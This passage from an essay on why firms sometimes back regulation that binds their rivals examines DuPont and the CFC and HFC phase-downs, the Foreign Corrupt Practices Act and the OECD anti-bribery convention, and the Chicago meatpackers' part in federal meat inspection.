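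CFCs were only a small part of the cost of the goods that contained them, so even such a large price increase was less likely to drive customers away. In a hypothetical $600 refrigerator containing $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%, to the cost of the refrigerator. A manufacturer would not pay the extra $18 voluntarily while its competitors avoided it, but it could pass most of it on to customers if all manufacturers had to pay. Users worried more about their existing equipment, which might become useless if the supply of CFCs ended too soon, so they cared about the timetable at least as much as the price.

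Even a limit on the old chemical can help its producers. In the first section's two-firm example, two careless firms each make 4 units and earn 16. If the government limits each firm to 3 units, the price rises from 4 to 6 and each earns 18, without spending anything on safety. Competitors who privately agreed to restrict output this way would be breaking American antitrust law. Maxwell and Briscoe acknowledge that an outsider might have seen the 1986 proposal as a way to prop up the price of a poorly performing product. They argue that it was valuable to DuPont mainly as a warning to customers. A refrigerator maker that expected CFCs to become scarce would start designing for something else, and DuPont would have a buyer for its substitutes. After Montreal, DuPont seems to have held its CFC prices down to keep those customers.

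### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

An American law could also have created a market for substitutes, but DuPont had already been through the aerosol ban, which applied to American producers and not to European ones. The ban had shifted world production towards the Europeans, much as the domestic rule in the first section's example favoured the foreign firm.

Glas wrote openly in his statement that limits on CFCs raised "significant trade and economic equity questions", so only joint action by countries would work. He also wanted any further American regulation to be consistent with international agreements, which would have tied the EPA to whatever other governments were willing to accept. DuPont expected them to accept less than the EPA wanted. The agency was pressing for a phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of twenty to thirty. The company therefore had reason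 to favour a treaty both because it would bind the Europeans and because it would probably be milder than the EPA's own rules.

DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on American negotiators being able to assure it that no provision would give European producers a competitive advantage. DuPont was insisting on the sixth condition, that a rule should reach all serious rivals, because even a treaty that formally bound everyone could have favoured one side. The fifth condition, that compliance can be checked, was fairly easy to meet. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they had already set up a reliable system for reporting production through their trade association.

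Hoechst, the largest CFC producer in Germany, later made a request that fits the levelling motive better than DuPont's does. In April 1989, under pressure from environmental campaigners, it committed to stopping production by 1995, and Solvay, the only other German producer, adopted the same date. The two companies then asked their government to work for matching reductions across Europe. Falkner says they wanted a level playing field. Hoechst had accepted the cost of stopping before it asked for the rule, and it ended production in 1994. Germany argued for a 1995 deadline in the European Community but could not persuade the other members.

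### Science, law, profit or patents

DuPont has always given science as its reason. Its spokesman Dwight Bedsole told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The speed of that decision and McFarland's place on the panel support the company's account. DuPont's reasoning in 1986 also supports it, because the company's position was consistent. It had said it was safe to wait while world production was flat, and it changed its mind when production began to grow.

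But the science did not determine either decision. In 1986 Glas described the uncertainties as large and expected them to remain so for many years, yet DuPont now treated uncertainty as a reason to act rather than wait, as it once had. Falkner argues that in 1988 the panel's report neither conclusively proved the case against CFCs nor required any particular policy. Most industries that used CFCs read it and still defended the Montreal limits as sufficient. In his view, DuPont expected regulation to end in a complete ban and wanted to help design an orderly one.

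Fear of stricter domestic law best explains the timing. In 1986, Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that harsh American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent it. DuPont had known about the substitutes and their higher prices since the late 1970s. It fought and defeated a ban that the EPA proposed in 1980, but by 1986 it no longer expected to win. Broockman's method of following one actor's position over time is useful here, because a company that wanted a ban simply for profit could have supported the EPA's first proposal.

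Profit still mattered, because it made controls much easier for DuPont to accept. A company with no substitute to sell would have had good reason to resist them for as long as possible. DuPont had research experience, some progress on substitutes and a low-margin CFC business that it could afford to lose. But its behaviour does not fit well with the strongest version of the profit theory, held by European producers at the time, that DuPont secretly had a substitute ready and wanted to catch its competitors unprepared. A company with such a lead would have pressed for a rapid ban, whereas DuPont asked for a freeze and a transition lasting decades. It also made its largest investments after the treaty, committing more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

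Falkner is sceptical of purely economic explanations. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, and he describes the treaty as a second-best outcome for producers, who had fought regulation for more than ten years and then had to pay for the conversion. This is a fair objection to the idea that DuPont engineered the ban from the start. It is less relevant to 1986, when preserving the old business no longer looked possible and the company was comparing one form of regulation with another. Because the CFC business was small, DuPont had little to gain from a ban by its own standards, but it also had little reason to damage its reputation by resisting one.

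The popular theory that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were expiring is the weakest of the four. The original patents had run out in the 1940s, which helps explain why CFCs became a cheap commodity but not why DuPont changed its position about forty years later. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part in the decision.

### What went against the company

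DuPont planned to replace CFCs with chemicals that did the same job, but many customers found they could manage without them. The electronics industry used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Chemical companies expected it to be especially hard to replace, and the American military's specifications required it. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a smaller firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner derived from natural materials could do the work. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business before it could offer a substitute.

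European aerosol makers also bypassed the chemical industry by choosing hydrocarbons, which did not harm the ozone layer and cost less than the producers' substitutes. In Germany, Greenpeace and a nearly bankrupt refrigerator factory developed a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons for cooling. By 1996, hydrocarbon models had taken 90% of the German market for household refrigerators. DuPont and its competitors did better in large commercial systems and in North America, where refrigeration companies had closer ties with them and American safety rules kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out.

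At the urging of environmental groups, Congress also imposed a windfall profits tax on CFCs to capture some of the money that producers would otherwise have made as supplies became scarce.

A more serious setback for DuPont was that regulation spread from CFCs, which it was ready to give up, to HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which damage the ozone layer much less but still contain chlorine. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. It warned Congress that companies would not invest in new plants if legislators might soon ban the product, and that users would then keep their CFCs for longer. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs in 1990 and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used of them. Internationally, the London revisions called only for voluntary restrictions on HCFCs, and DuPont and Atochem later won fairly lenient deadlines.

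DuPont stopped making CFCs later than it intended. It had planned to stop in 1994, but American car makers complained that the air conditioners in 140 million vehicles depended on CFCs, and the government asked the company to continue for another year.

### The same argument over HFCs

The industry's longer-term replacements were HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs too. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in 2020, which requires an 85% cut in American production and consumption of HFCs by 2036, and the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

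Much of the industry supported the change, including the Alliance that DuPont had helped found in 1980 to oppose CFC regulation, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy. According to *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026), the AIM Act won unusual bipartisan support partly because companies making alternative coolants were scattered across the country. HARDI, an association of heating and cooling distributors, says the industry was preparing for the transition before the Act became law.

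The Act limits the total supply of HFCs and lets the EPA restrict their use in specific types of equipment. In May 2026 the agency relaxed its equipment restrictions. Under the 2023 version, most new supermarket systems would soon have needed refrigerants with a global warming potential of no more than 150 or 300, where carbon dioxide counts as 1. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) raises the limit to 1,400 until 2032 and sets a limit of 700 for cold-storage warehouses over the same period. The agency estimates that its changes will save $976 million by 2050. Chemnick reports that the agency fully counted only the savings from buying cheaper equipment and did not measure the effect on manufacturers that had developed alternatives.

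Those manufacturers objected strongly. Hillphoenix, which makes grocery refrigeration systems that use carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to meet the original deadlines. John Hurst, the Alliance's director, complained that foreign manufacturers could now keep selling old models and that "you're basically rewarding the companies that did not invest". His complaint is a plain example of the levelling motive. Unlike the careful firm in the first section's example, a manufacturer that has rebuilt its factory cannot get the money back by dropping its precautions. The 2023 rule helped create its own supporters because companies had invested to meet its deadlines.

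But their customers, the supermarket chains, backed the delay. The Alliance and the main equipment makers' association, AHRI, criticised them for it in a statement carried in HPAC's *AHRI* (2026). They argued that the delay would end up hurting the supermarkets. The legal supply of HFCs is still shrinking, so the price should rise if stores keep installing equipment that needs them. Other businesses had wanted relief from the start. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) notes that the agency acted after several industry groups had petitioned against the 2023 rule or challenged it in court. Even HARDI, which opposed the delay, welcomed the package's repeal of a deadline for installing older air conditioners, because the deadline would have hurt its members.

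AHRI and the Alliance sued the EPA in June 2026 to overturn the delay. In August they asked the federal appeals court in Washington to speed up the case, which would allow arguments by December and a ruling as early as 2027, according to Cheuk (2026), *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*. California filed its own suit in July (Chemnick, 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*). Alta Refrigeration, a manufacturer, is also suing, but because it thinks the agency should have weakened the rules further (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). The AIM Act remains in force, and in June the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that sought to curb the EPA's power under it (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

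## A law that bound only one country's firms: foreign bribery

After the aerosol ban helped its European rivals, DuPont insisted that any further limits on CFCs bind them too. American exporters in many industries had a similar complaint from 1977, when Congress made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials. Most of their competitors could still do so legally.

A ban on bribery protects honest government and fair competition rather than safety. The case is useful here because it isolates one reason a firm cannot drop a costly precaution, that a national law binds it even abroad.

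### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) grew out of the Watergate scandal. Investigators tracing illegal corporate gifts to President Nixon's re-election campaign found that large companies also kept secret funds to pay foreign officials. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, invited firms to come forward, and more than 400 admitted to questionable payments totalling over $300 million. The defence contractor Lockheed had paid Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka.

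The Act forbids companies from giving anything of value to a foreign official, party or candidate to win or keep business. It also requires companies listed on American exchanges to keep accurate accounts, which makes bribes harder to hide. The SEC and the Justice Department enforce it, and executives who break it can go to prison.

The law did not start as a request from industry. According to *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017), its sponsors worried mainly about the Cold War, because news of American bribes had toppled friendly governments and supported the Soviet claim that capitalism was corrupt. Senator William Proxmire argued that bribery by some companies "casts a shadow on all US companies", which extends the idea of shared reputation to a whole country's business. Several executives whose companies had paid bribes told Congress that a ban would help them, since officials would demand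 less from a company that could not legally pay, but the National Association of Manufacturers disagreed.

By contrast, roughly half the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy economies, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. They included Germany, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. At a tax rate of 50%, a $10 million bribe would have cost a German company only $5 million. In some countries, embassy staff also helped companies work out whom to pay.

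In *Easier Done Than Said* (2012), the political scientist Ellen Gutterman describes the exporters' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which a company does better by bribing whether or not its rivals do, but efficient companies end up worse off when everyone bribes than when nobody does. Efficient exporters would therefore gain from a ban that covered everyone. The 1977 Act instead left American exporters competing with foreign rivals that could still bribe.

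### What the ban cost exporters

In 1981 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 250 companies chosen at random from the thousand largest American industrial firms. In its report, *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* (1981), more than 30% of respondents that did business abroad cited the bribery ban as one reason American companies were losing business there. About 55% thought the accounting rules cost more than they were worth. The companies had an interest in complaining, and their opinions do not show how many contracts anyone lost.

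The GAO says it began the survey itself. Brewster writes that the Reagan administration commissioned it, which would make it look like part of a campaign against the Act, but the SEC's general counsel was already commenting on a draft three days after Reagan took office (Ferrara memorandum, 1981). The GAO's recommendations also left the bribery ban in place. The GAO wanted Congress to drop the criminal penalties for bad accounting and to press the president for an international agreement.

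*Forbidden Payment*, a study of American business in countries where bribery was common, provides better evidence of a real cost. It found that American business activity in those countries fell sharply after 1977 on four measures, and concluded that the law had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important.

Yet the government hardly enforced the Act. Brewster counts 40 cases between 1977 and 1996. In the first five years, prosecutors charged only one company with foreign bribery, and it was fined $50,000. She concludes that the cost to American business was moderate at most. The two findings are compatible if companies obeyed the law because the consequences of being caught were too serious to risk, even though they were unlikely to be caught. The GAO survey gives this some support. About 90% of respondents had written codes of conduct on the use of company money and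 the recording of transactions, and nearly all of those codes covered improper foreign payments.

### Repeal first, then a treaty

For the Act's first decade, most business lobbying aimed to weaken it. Under the original law, a company was liable if it had "reason to know" that its agent would pass money on as a bribe. A 1981 bill by Senator John Chafee would have removed that phrase and taken enforcement away from the SEC. Testifying for the National Association of Manufacturers, an executive of the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand asked Congress to let the president suspend the bribery ban. The Senate passed Chafee's bill, but opponents in the House held up this and similar proposals for years.

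Congress finally amended the Act in 1988, in a few pages of a huge trade bill. The amendment made companies liable only if they knew about a bribe, although deliberately avoiding finding out still counted as knowing. The SEC kept its role. Congress also told the president to negotiate an anti-bribery agreement through the OECD. Some lobbyists wanted him to have the power to suspend the ban if the talks failed, but Congress did not grant it.

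By the late 1990s the National Association of Manufacturers, the Business Roundtable and other former critics of the Act supported a treaty to extend its principle to their foreign competitors. In May 1998 the chief executives of 35 companies, including General Electric (GE), Boeing, Merck and DuPont, wrote to a senator urging quick ratification, so that less committed governments could not use American delay as an excuse. Ingersoll-Rand's chief executive also signed, seventeen years after the company had asked for a power to suspend the law.

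The sequence, which matters more than the letter, suggests that most of these firms wanted their rivals bound only as a second choice, after failing to loosen the law on themselves. Gutterman reads the change the same way. Critics were already calling for an international agreement in the early 1980s, but at that time they gave up nothing by asking for one and gained another argument against a law that applied only to Americans.

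In 1992 GE settled charges that it had paid $11 million in bribes to sell aircraft engines to the Israeli government. The penalties of $68.5 million were the largest under the Act before 1997 and came to more than a fifth of the $300 million in revenue from the deal. Jack Welch, the chief executive, decided that bribery was a quality problem, like engine failure, and that the company needed systems to prevent it. Once GE had decided to obey strict rules, it wanted its competitors to obey them too, and it became a leader of the treaty campaign in the International Chamber of Commerce.

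Brewster's account of Welch's reasoning comes from an interview more than twenty years later, so it may be too favourable to him. Still, GE's lobbying is a good example of the levelling motive. GE had already paid for breaking the law and was spending money to comply with it, while other firms could treat it as a remote risk. Brewster says Boeing and Merck also came to see a ban on bribery as good for their business and wanted stricter enforcement at home and abroad.

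### The OECD convention

US administrations had sought a treaty since the 1970s. Talks at the United Nations broke down over Cold War disputes and whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Trade negotiators from other countries did not regard bribery as a trade issue. The OECD adopted a general principle against bribery in 1976 and did nothing further for years.

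Two changes in the 1990s made agreement possible. First, new research linked corruption to failed development, whereas economists had once suggested that bribes might help business get round slow bureaucracies. In 1996 the World Bank's president called corruption a "cancer". Second, corruption scandals at home made it awkward for European politicians to defend bribery abroad. The British, French and German governments still feared losing arms and construction contracts. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and the International Chamber of Commerce lobbied them to join.

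The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention opened for signature in December 1997 and took effect in February 1999. Each member had to make foreign bribery a crime, require honest accounts and help other members gather evidence. To reassure countries that feared acting alone, the convention would take effect only after ratification by five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten countries' combined exports. The match treaty of 1906 could protect members' home markets with an import ban, but exporters bidding for a contract in a third country needed the law to bind rival bidders.

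### Prosecutions after the treaty

American enforcement then grew sharply. Brewster counts 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, compared with the 40 of the first two decades. The average of the ten largest penalties rose from under $10 million to $484 million, and foreign companies paid seven of the ten largest in the later period. The German engineering company Siemens paid $800 million and Alstom of France paid $772 million.

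Brewster argues that the treaty made this possible. Before 1997, prosecutors could have successfully pursued few foreign companies, so strict enforcement would have hurt mainly American ones, and successive administrations avoided conflict with business by not enforcing the law strictly. American law already covered foreign companies listed on American exchanges, but their governments objected to prosecutions and refused to hand over evidence. The treaty removed that objection and required them to cooperate. For example, a French inquiry into bribes in Nigeria gave American officials leads on the French company Technip and its American partner Halliburton.

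Officials presented the policy to business in these terms. In 2006 Alice Fisher, a senior Justice Department official, told an audience of lawyers that enforcement was "making sure that your competitors do not gain an unfair advantage".

Two other developments contributed to the increase, as Brewster acknowledges. Far more foreign companies had listed their shares in the United States by 1997, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron fraud, led more companies to report their own violations. But the Justice Department was already investigating at least 75 cases by 1998, four years before Sarbanes-Oxley, which supports her view that the change began with the treaty.

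### Why Congress did not repeal the Act

Gutterman thinks that business interests cannot explain why the law survived long enough for a treaty to build on it. Powerful companies spent a decade trying to weaken it, with a sympathetic president for most of that time, and got very little. She thinks it survived for moral reasons. After Watergate, no politician could publicly defend bribery, so repeal was "easier done than said". At his own hearing, Chafee repeatedly said that he did not condone bribery, and an executive supporting his bill complained of having to say the same.

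Brewster replies that moral feeling alone would not have saved the Act if it had cost businesses a lot of money. Presidents kept those costs low by rarely enforcing the Act, which gave businesses much of what they wanted without legislators having to vote to allow bribery.

Gutterman's argument explains why the prohibition stayed on the books, and Brewster's explains why it had so little effect for twenty years. The moral norm was strong enough to protect the wording of the statute but not to make the government enforce it. The fate of Chafee's bill fits both arguments. The Senate passed it by voice vote, which records no names, so the norm did not stop senators from voting to weaken the law when none of them had to answer for it individually.

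### How level the field became

Companies like GE wanted their competitors to face the same law, and by 2016 many of the largest did, mainly because American prosecutors pursued them. The convention's designers had expected each country to police its own exporters, but Brewster reported in 2014 that well over half of the member states had never prosecuted one of their own citizens or companies for foreign bribery. By 2017 Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were bringing cases regularly, while most other members were doing little or nothing. China, the world's largest exporter of goods, has not joined the convention.

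Large multinationals that sold shares or moved money in the United States therefore competed on fairly equal terms. An American company bidding against a smaller foreign rival with no American connections was still at a disadvantage. Some foreign firms, however, had reason to think that enforcement favored American companies. Brewster cites research by Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis, who found, after adjusting for the size of the bribe, that the Justice Department imposed higher penalties on foreign companies. The study could not account for the strength of the evidence or how much each company cooperated, so it doesn't prove discrimination.

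Recent enforcement outside the United States has been mixed. Morrison Foerster's newsletter for February 2026 reported failed foreign-bribery prosecutions in the United Kingdom and Belgium. Its *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reported that Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running investigations in autumn 2026. *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (Kozlov, 2026) points to signs that European countries intend to uphold anti-bribery norms without American help, and to obstacles in their way.

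### The pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception, and to review the existing ones. His *Executive Order 14209* (2025) justified this by saying that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness". According to IBA Global Insight, a magazine for lawyers, Trump told reporters that the law "sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster".

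Exporters had made the same complaint in 1977, but since then most of the largest penalties had fallen on foreign companies. The complaint was more accurate about rivals whom neither American prosecutors nor their own governments were pursuing. The order is also hard to reconcile with the convention, which forbids members to let "considerations of national economic interest" influence enforcement.

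The pause ended on 9 June 2025, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury lists their priorities as bribery connected with drug cartels and other criminal organisations, bribery that harms American companies, and corruption affecting infrastructure or strategic interests. The second priority keeps part of the aim of levelling competition but applies it selectively, because a prosecutor looking for harm to American companies has more reason to pursue a foreign bidder who won a contract by bribery than an American one. If enforcement follows that pattern, the law will mainly raise costs for foreign rivals of American firms, although it once burdened only the American firms.

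Some effects of the pause outlasted it. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the review led the department to cut short at least four agreements under which companies had avoided prosecution by promising to reform. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) notes that prosecutors dropped some cases just before trial and that the SEC appeared to have disbanded its specialist unit. But prosecutors also won convictions at trial and indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years.

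The Justice Department brought three corporate enforcement actions in 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for January 2026* (2026). It brought 37 in 2019, the peak year, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, though that figure may include cases against individuals. Penalties reached a record of nearly $6 billion in 2020 (Morrison Foerster's *FCPA Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration*). Both peaks came during the first term of President Trump, who has also presided over the Act's suspension.

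Activity remained slow in early 2026 (Miller & Chevalier, *FCPA Spring Review 2026*, 2026). In July an agricultural company agreed to pay $10 million and overhaul its compliance programme (Appel, *Ag company pays $10M and overhauls compliance under DOJ agreement*, 2026). In October a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty in a case that his employer had settled in 2012. *Anti-Corruption Enforcement and Compliance* (Segall, Drew and Sawyer, 2026) says that reports that the law is dead seem exaggerated, while *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) concludes that the pause and staff cuts have weakened enforcement. Both views can be right, because the government is still bringing cases, but far fewer.

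The Act and the convention are still in force, and a company that pays a bribe now could face prosecution under a later president, so cautious firms have a reason to keep their compliance programmes. But the equal footing that GE and its allies had sought depended on steady prosecution, mostly by one government, and a president could interrupt it without a vote in Congress or the consent of any other member of the treaty.

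The temptation to cheat also lasts longer with bribery than it did with matches, where makers who had changed their recipe had little to gain by going back. A company that has made many honest bids can still use a bribe to win the next contract. An exporter that wants its rivals bound therefore needs governments to keep enforcing the rule for as long as the companies compete.

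## Inspection as proof of quality: the Chicago meatpackers

The exporters who campaigned for the bribery convention wanted governments to restrain their rivals. The large Chicago meatpackers, by contrast, first turned to their own government because they needed an official stamp to persuade foreigners to buy American pork.

A buyer in Hamburg could not tell whether a ham from Chicago came from a healthy pig. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap 2006) calls this a "lemons" problem. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay extra for good ones, so producers are not rewarded for taking care. Law and Libecap quote a congressman of the 1880s who compared food with shoes. A customer who buys paper-soled shoes finds out by wearing them and can then avoid the seller, but it takes a scientist to detect adulterated food. A packer's own assurance does little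 to reassure buyers, because a dishonest packer would give the same one. A certificate from a government inspector, who does not profit from the sale, is more convincing.

### European bans and the first inspection laws

Italy restricted imports of American pigs in 1879, France followed in 1881, and Germany banned American pork in 1883, according to Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963). The main fear was trichinosis, a disease caused by a parasitic worm in undercooked pork. European farmers and packers also wanted protection from cheap American meat, and politicians could defend a health ban more easily than a tariff. American meat exports were worth $134 million in 1881, $69 million in 1882 and $59 million in 1889, according to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024).

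At first the packers hesitated to ask for federal inspection, because the request might look like an admission that their meat was unsafe. But in 1883 Philip Armour, who ran one of the largest firms, invited a government scientist to inspect hogs at his plant. A year later the packers' lobbyist proposed a voluntary system in which the packers would pay for inspections of exports. Congress instead created the Bureau of Animal Industry to control livestock disease, over the lobbyist's objections.

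In 1890 the Senate considered a bill to inspect salted pork and live animals for export at public expense. The draft put the inspectors at the ports and required pork to have been in salt for sixty days. Armour's company sent a lobbyist, who got the inspections moved to Chicago and the pork rules limited to countries that demanded them. The bill became law in August but failed in its purpose, because inspectors did not examine animals at slaughter and the foreign bans stayed in place.

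The Meat Inspection Act of March 1891 closed that gap. Inspectors would examine animals for export before and after slaughter, and could inspect meat for sale in other states. Taxpayers still paid for the inspections. Kolko reports that Germany and five other countries lifted their bans in 1891 and 1892, although European governments soon imposed new medical standards to protect their own industries. By 1900 exports had recovered to $114 million. Newman adds that the stamp let the big packers charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for each product.

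### Butchers and cattlemen

Other groups besides exporters wanted the 1891 law. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap 1991) traces it partly to local slaughterhouses and to the farmers who sold livestock to the Chicago firms. The paper links the law closely to the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, since both reflected concern about the power of the big packers, whom critics called the "Beef Trust".

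Refrigerated rail cars allowed Chicago packers to slaughter cattle centrally and ship only the dressed carcasses east, where they undercut local butchers. The butchers told customers that Chicago beef was stale or diseased. In 1889 the butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that cattle be inspected alive, which would have shut out beef from animals killed in Chicago. Several states banned Chicago beef until the Supreme Court overturned their laws in 1890, as Wade (1991) recounts in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*.

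According to Law and Libecap, the butchers and cattlemen hoped that federal inspection would hold back the dressed-beef trade, while the packers hoped it would open foreign markets. The packers were right. They took up inspection quickly, and by 1900 federal inspectors worked in 149 packing houses in 46 cities.

Even when inspection was free, the stamp could cost a packer money, because the packer lost any animal the inspector condemned, while a small competitor with no inspector could still sell a diseased one. Some of the big packers secretly sold condemned meat in the United States, and in 1895 Congress set penalties for selling it across state lines. By 1904 inspectors were examining 73% of the animals that the big packers killed. Kolko says the big packers resented the advantage of smaller packers that inspection did not reach, which is the levelling motive. Not all the small firms were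 avoiding inspection, though. President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress in 1906 that the Department of Agriculture could not afford inspectors for every establishment that wanted them.

### *The Jungle* and the value of the stamp

Upton Sinclair, a socialist, published his novel *The Jungle* in February 1906 to win sympathy for packinghouse workers. Readers were more disturbed by what he wrote about their food, including claims that rats and diseased animals went into the meat. Wade considers him an unreliable witness. Sinclair claimed in his autobiography that he went through the plants "again and again", but in 1906 he had told an interviewer that he made only three visits. The Department of Agriculture's investigators also accused him of deliberate misrepresentation, though they had their own inspection service to defend.

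Roosevelt sent two outsiders to Chicago, the reformer James Reynolds and the commissioner of labor Charles Neill. Their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (1906), covered two and a half weeks in the city. They found that workers handled carcasses fairly cleanly as far as the cooling room, but after that shovelled meat from filthy floors and stood on the cutting tables in dirty shoes. In one plant the investigators saw a heap of scraps that included pigskin and bits of rope, and the man in charge said it would go into "potted ham".

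Government inspectors saw none of this, because the law limited them to checking the animal's health at slaughter. Yet the cans carried a label saying the contents had been inspected under the 1891 Act, followed by the words "Quality guaranteed". The packers used the government's certificate to vouch for a process that no inspector had watched. Newman objects that neither investigator knew the industry and that both disliked big business. This may have coloured their descriptions of the killing floor, but anyone could check the label against the law.

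When Roosevelt sent the report to Congress on 4 June, he warned that without a new law he would forbid inspection labels on canned meat. The packers stood to lose the official guarantee they had spent years obtaining.

The packers were already losing customers. Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co., told a House committee that his firm's exports had fallen by half. Charles Armour estimated that the packers' combined business had shrunk by £30 million a year. The Taranaki Daily News' *Chicago Meat Scandals* (1906) reported both figures. Armour's estimate, about $146 million at the time, exceeds the $115 million that Newman gives for all American meat exports in 1906, so it must either include heavy losses at home or be exaggerated. Newman blames the novel for a further fall in exports to $68 million by 1914, but much else could have affected trade over those eight years.

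Cattle raisers suffered too, although they had no control over the packing rooms. The Sunday Oregonian's *Written by Woman* (1906) reports that the manager of a large Colorado ranch expected cattle prices to fall $1 per hundred pounds by autumn. Another Colorado stockman told the committee about a restaurant customer who had been reading about the beef inquiry and ordered mutton chops instead of steak.

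### What the packers fought

Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana drafted an inspection bill in May, and the Senate passed it without opposition on the 25th as an amendment to an agricultural spending bill. The amendment extended inspection to processed meat, gave the Department of Agriculture power to set sanitary rules, and required packers to pay for inspection and put dates on cans.

Newspapers gave different accounts of how the packers responded. The Marshall Tribune (1906), an Oklahoma paper, described a "panicky but concerted campaign" to modify or defeat the bill. In The Houston Post (1906) of 5 June, the packers said they were "heartily in favor" of more efficient inspection and of sanitary rules. The Post printed this statement the day after Roosevelt released the report, and Broockman's work on Medicare is a reason to distrust statements timed this way. But unlike the manufacturers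 in his case, the packers had supported some form of federal inspection for two decades. They objected mainly to particular terms of the new bill.

One dispute was over who would pay for inspection. Roosevelt wanted a fee of no more than eight cents on each animal, because he feared that Congress would underfund inspection once the public lost interest. Wilson told the committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". The packers had offered to pay for export inspection in 1884, when they were shut out of much of Europe, but they had since received free inspection for fifteen years.

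Cattle raisers also opposed the fee, because they expected the packers to deduct it from what they paid for cattle. But they had more to lose from a long scandal. A price drop of $1 per hundred pounds would cost a rancher $10 on a thousand-pound steer, 125 times the highest fee. Their lawyer, Samuel Cowan, said they would rather bear the cost of inspection than go without the law.

The packers opposed dates on cans because they thought shoppers would reject old meat that was still good, but they were willing to let inspectors re-examine older cans. In other words, they wanted customers to rely on the government's judgement rather than judge the meat by the age of the can.

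The packers also wanted a right to go to court. James Wadsworth, chairman of the House agriculture committee and an ally of the packers, proposed a substitute bill that made the Treasury pay for inspection, left out the dates, and let any company challenge an inspector's ruling in federal court. Democrats on the committee called the court provision "a sword over the heads of the inspectors". The Commoner's *Mr. Roosevelt and the Meat Inspection Bill* (1906) prints the angry letters that followed. Roosevelt called the substitute "very, very bad", and Wadsworth replied that the packers had insisted on a rigid law because "their life depends upon it". That is hard to accept in full, because a foreign buyer would have less reason to trust a stamp if the packer could tie up an unfavourable inspection in litigation.

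The two sides moved closer within days. On 18 June a cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *American Meat Scandals* (1906) reported that the packers were preparing to accept the stricter terms Roosevelt wanted, largely because of protests from British consumers. The same day, in the *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Redfield Proctor* (1906), the president told the senator that any of several ways of funding inspection would work, as long as the inspection was complete. The House would not give way on cost or dates, so Beveridge conceded both, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 30 June.

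| Issue | Beveridge's amendment | What the packers wanted | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of processed meat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal sanitary rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who pays | Packers | Treasury | Treasury |
| Dates on cans | Yes | No | No |
| Special right to court review | No | Yes | No |

Congress provided $3 million for inspection, compared with a previous peak of $800,000. This partly addressed Roosevelt's fear that the inspectors would run out of money.

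### Did the packers want the law?

Kolko, a New Left historian who argued that the period's reforms served big business, thinks the large packers wanted regulation. He calls them "warm friends of regulation", especially when it fell on their small competitors. He has good evidence that they valued the law that passed. The financier George Perkins wrote to J. P. Morgan that it would give the packers "a government certificate for their goods". In August, when the secretary of agriculture promised packers the most severe inspection on earth, the minutes recorded "loud applause". But by then the packers had won the disputes over the cost of inspection and the dating of cans, so the applause does not show that they would have welcomed Beveridge's version.

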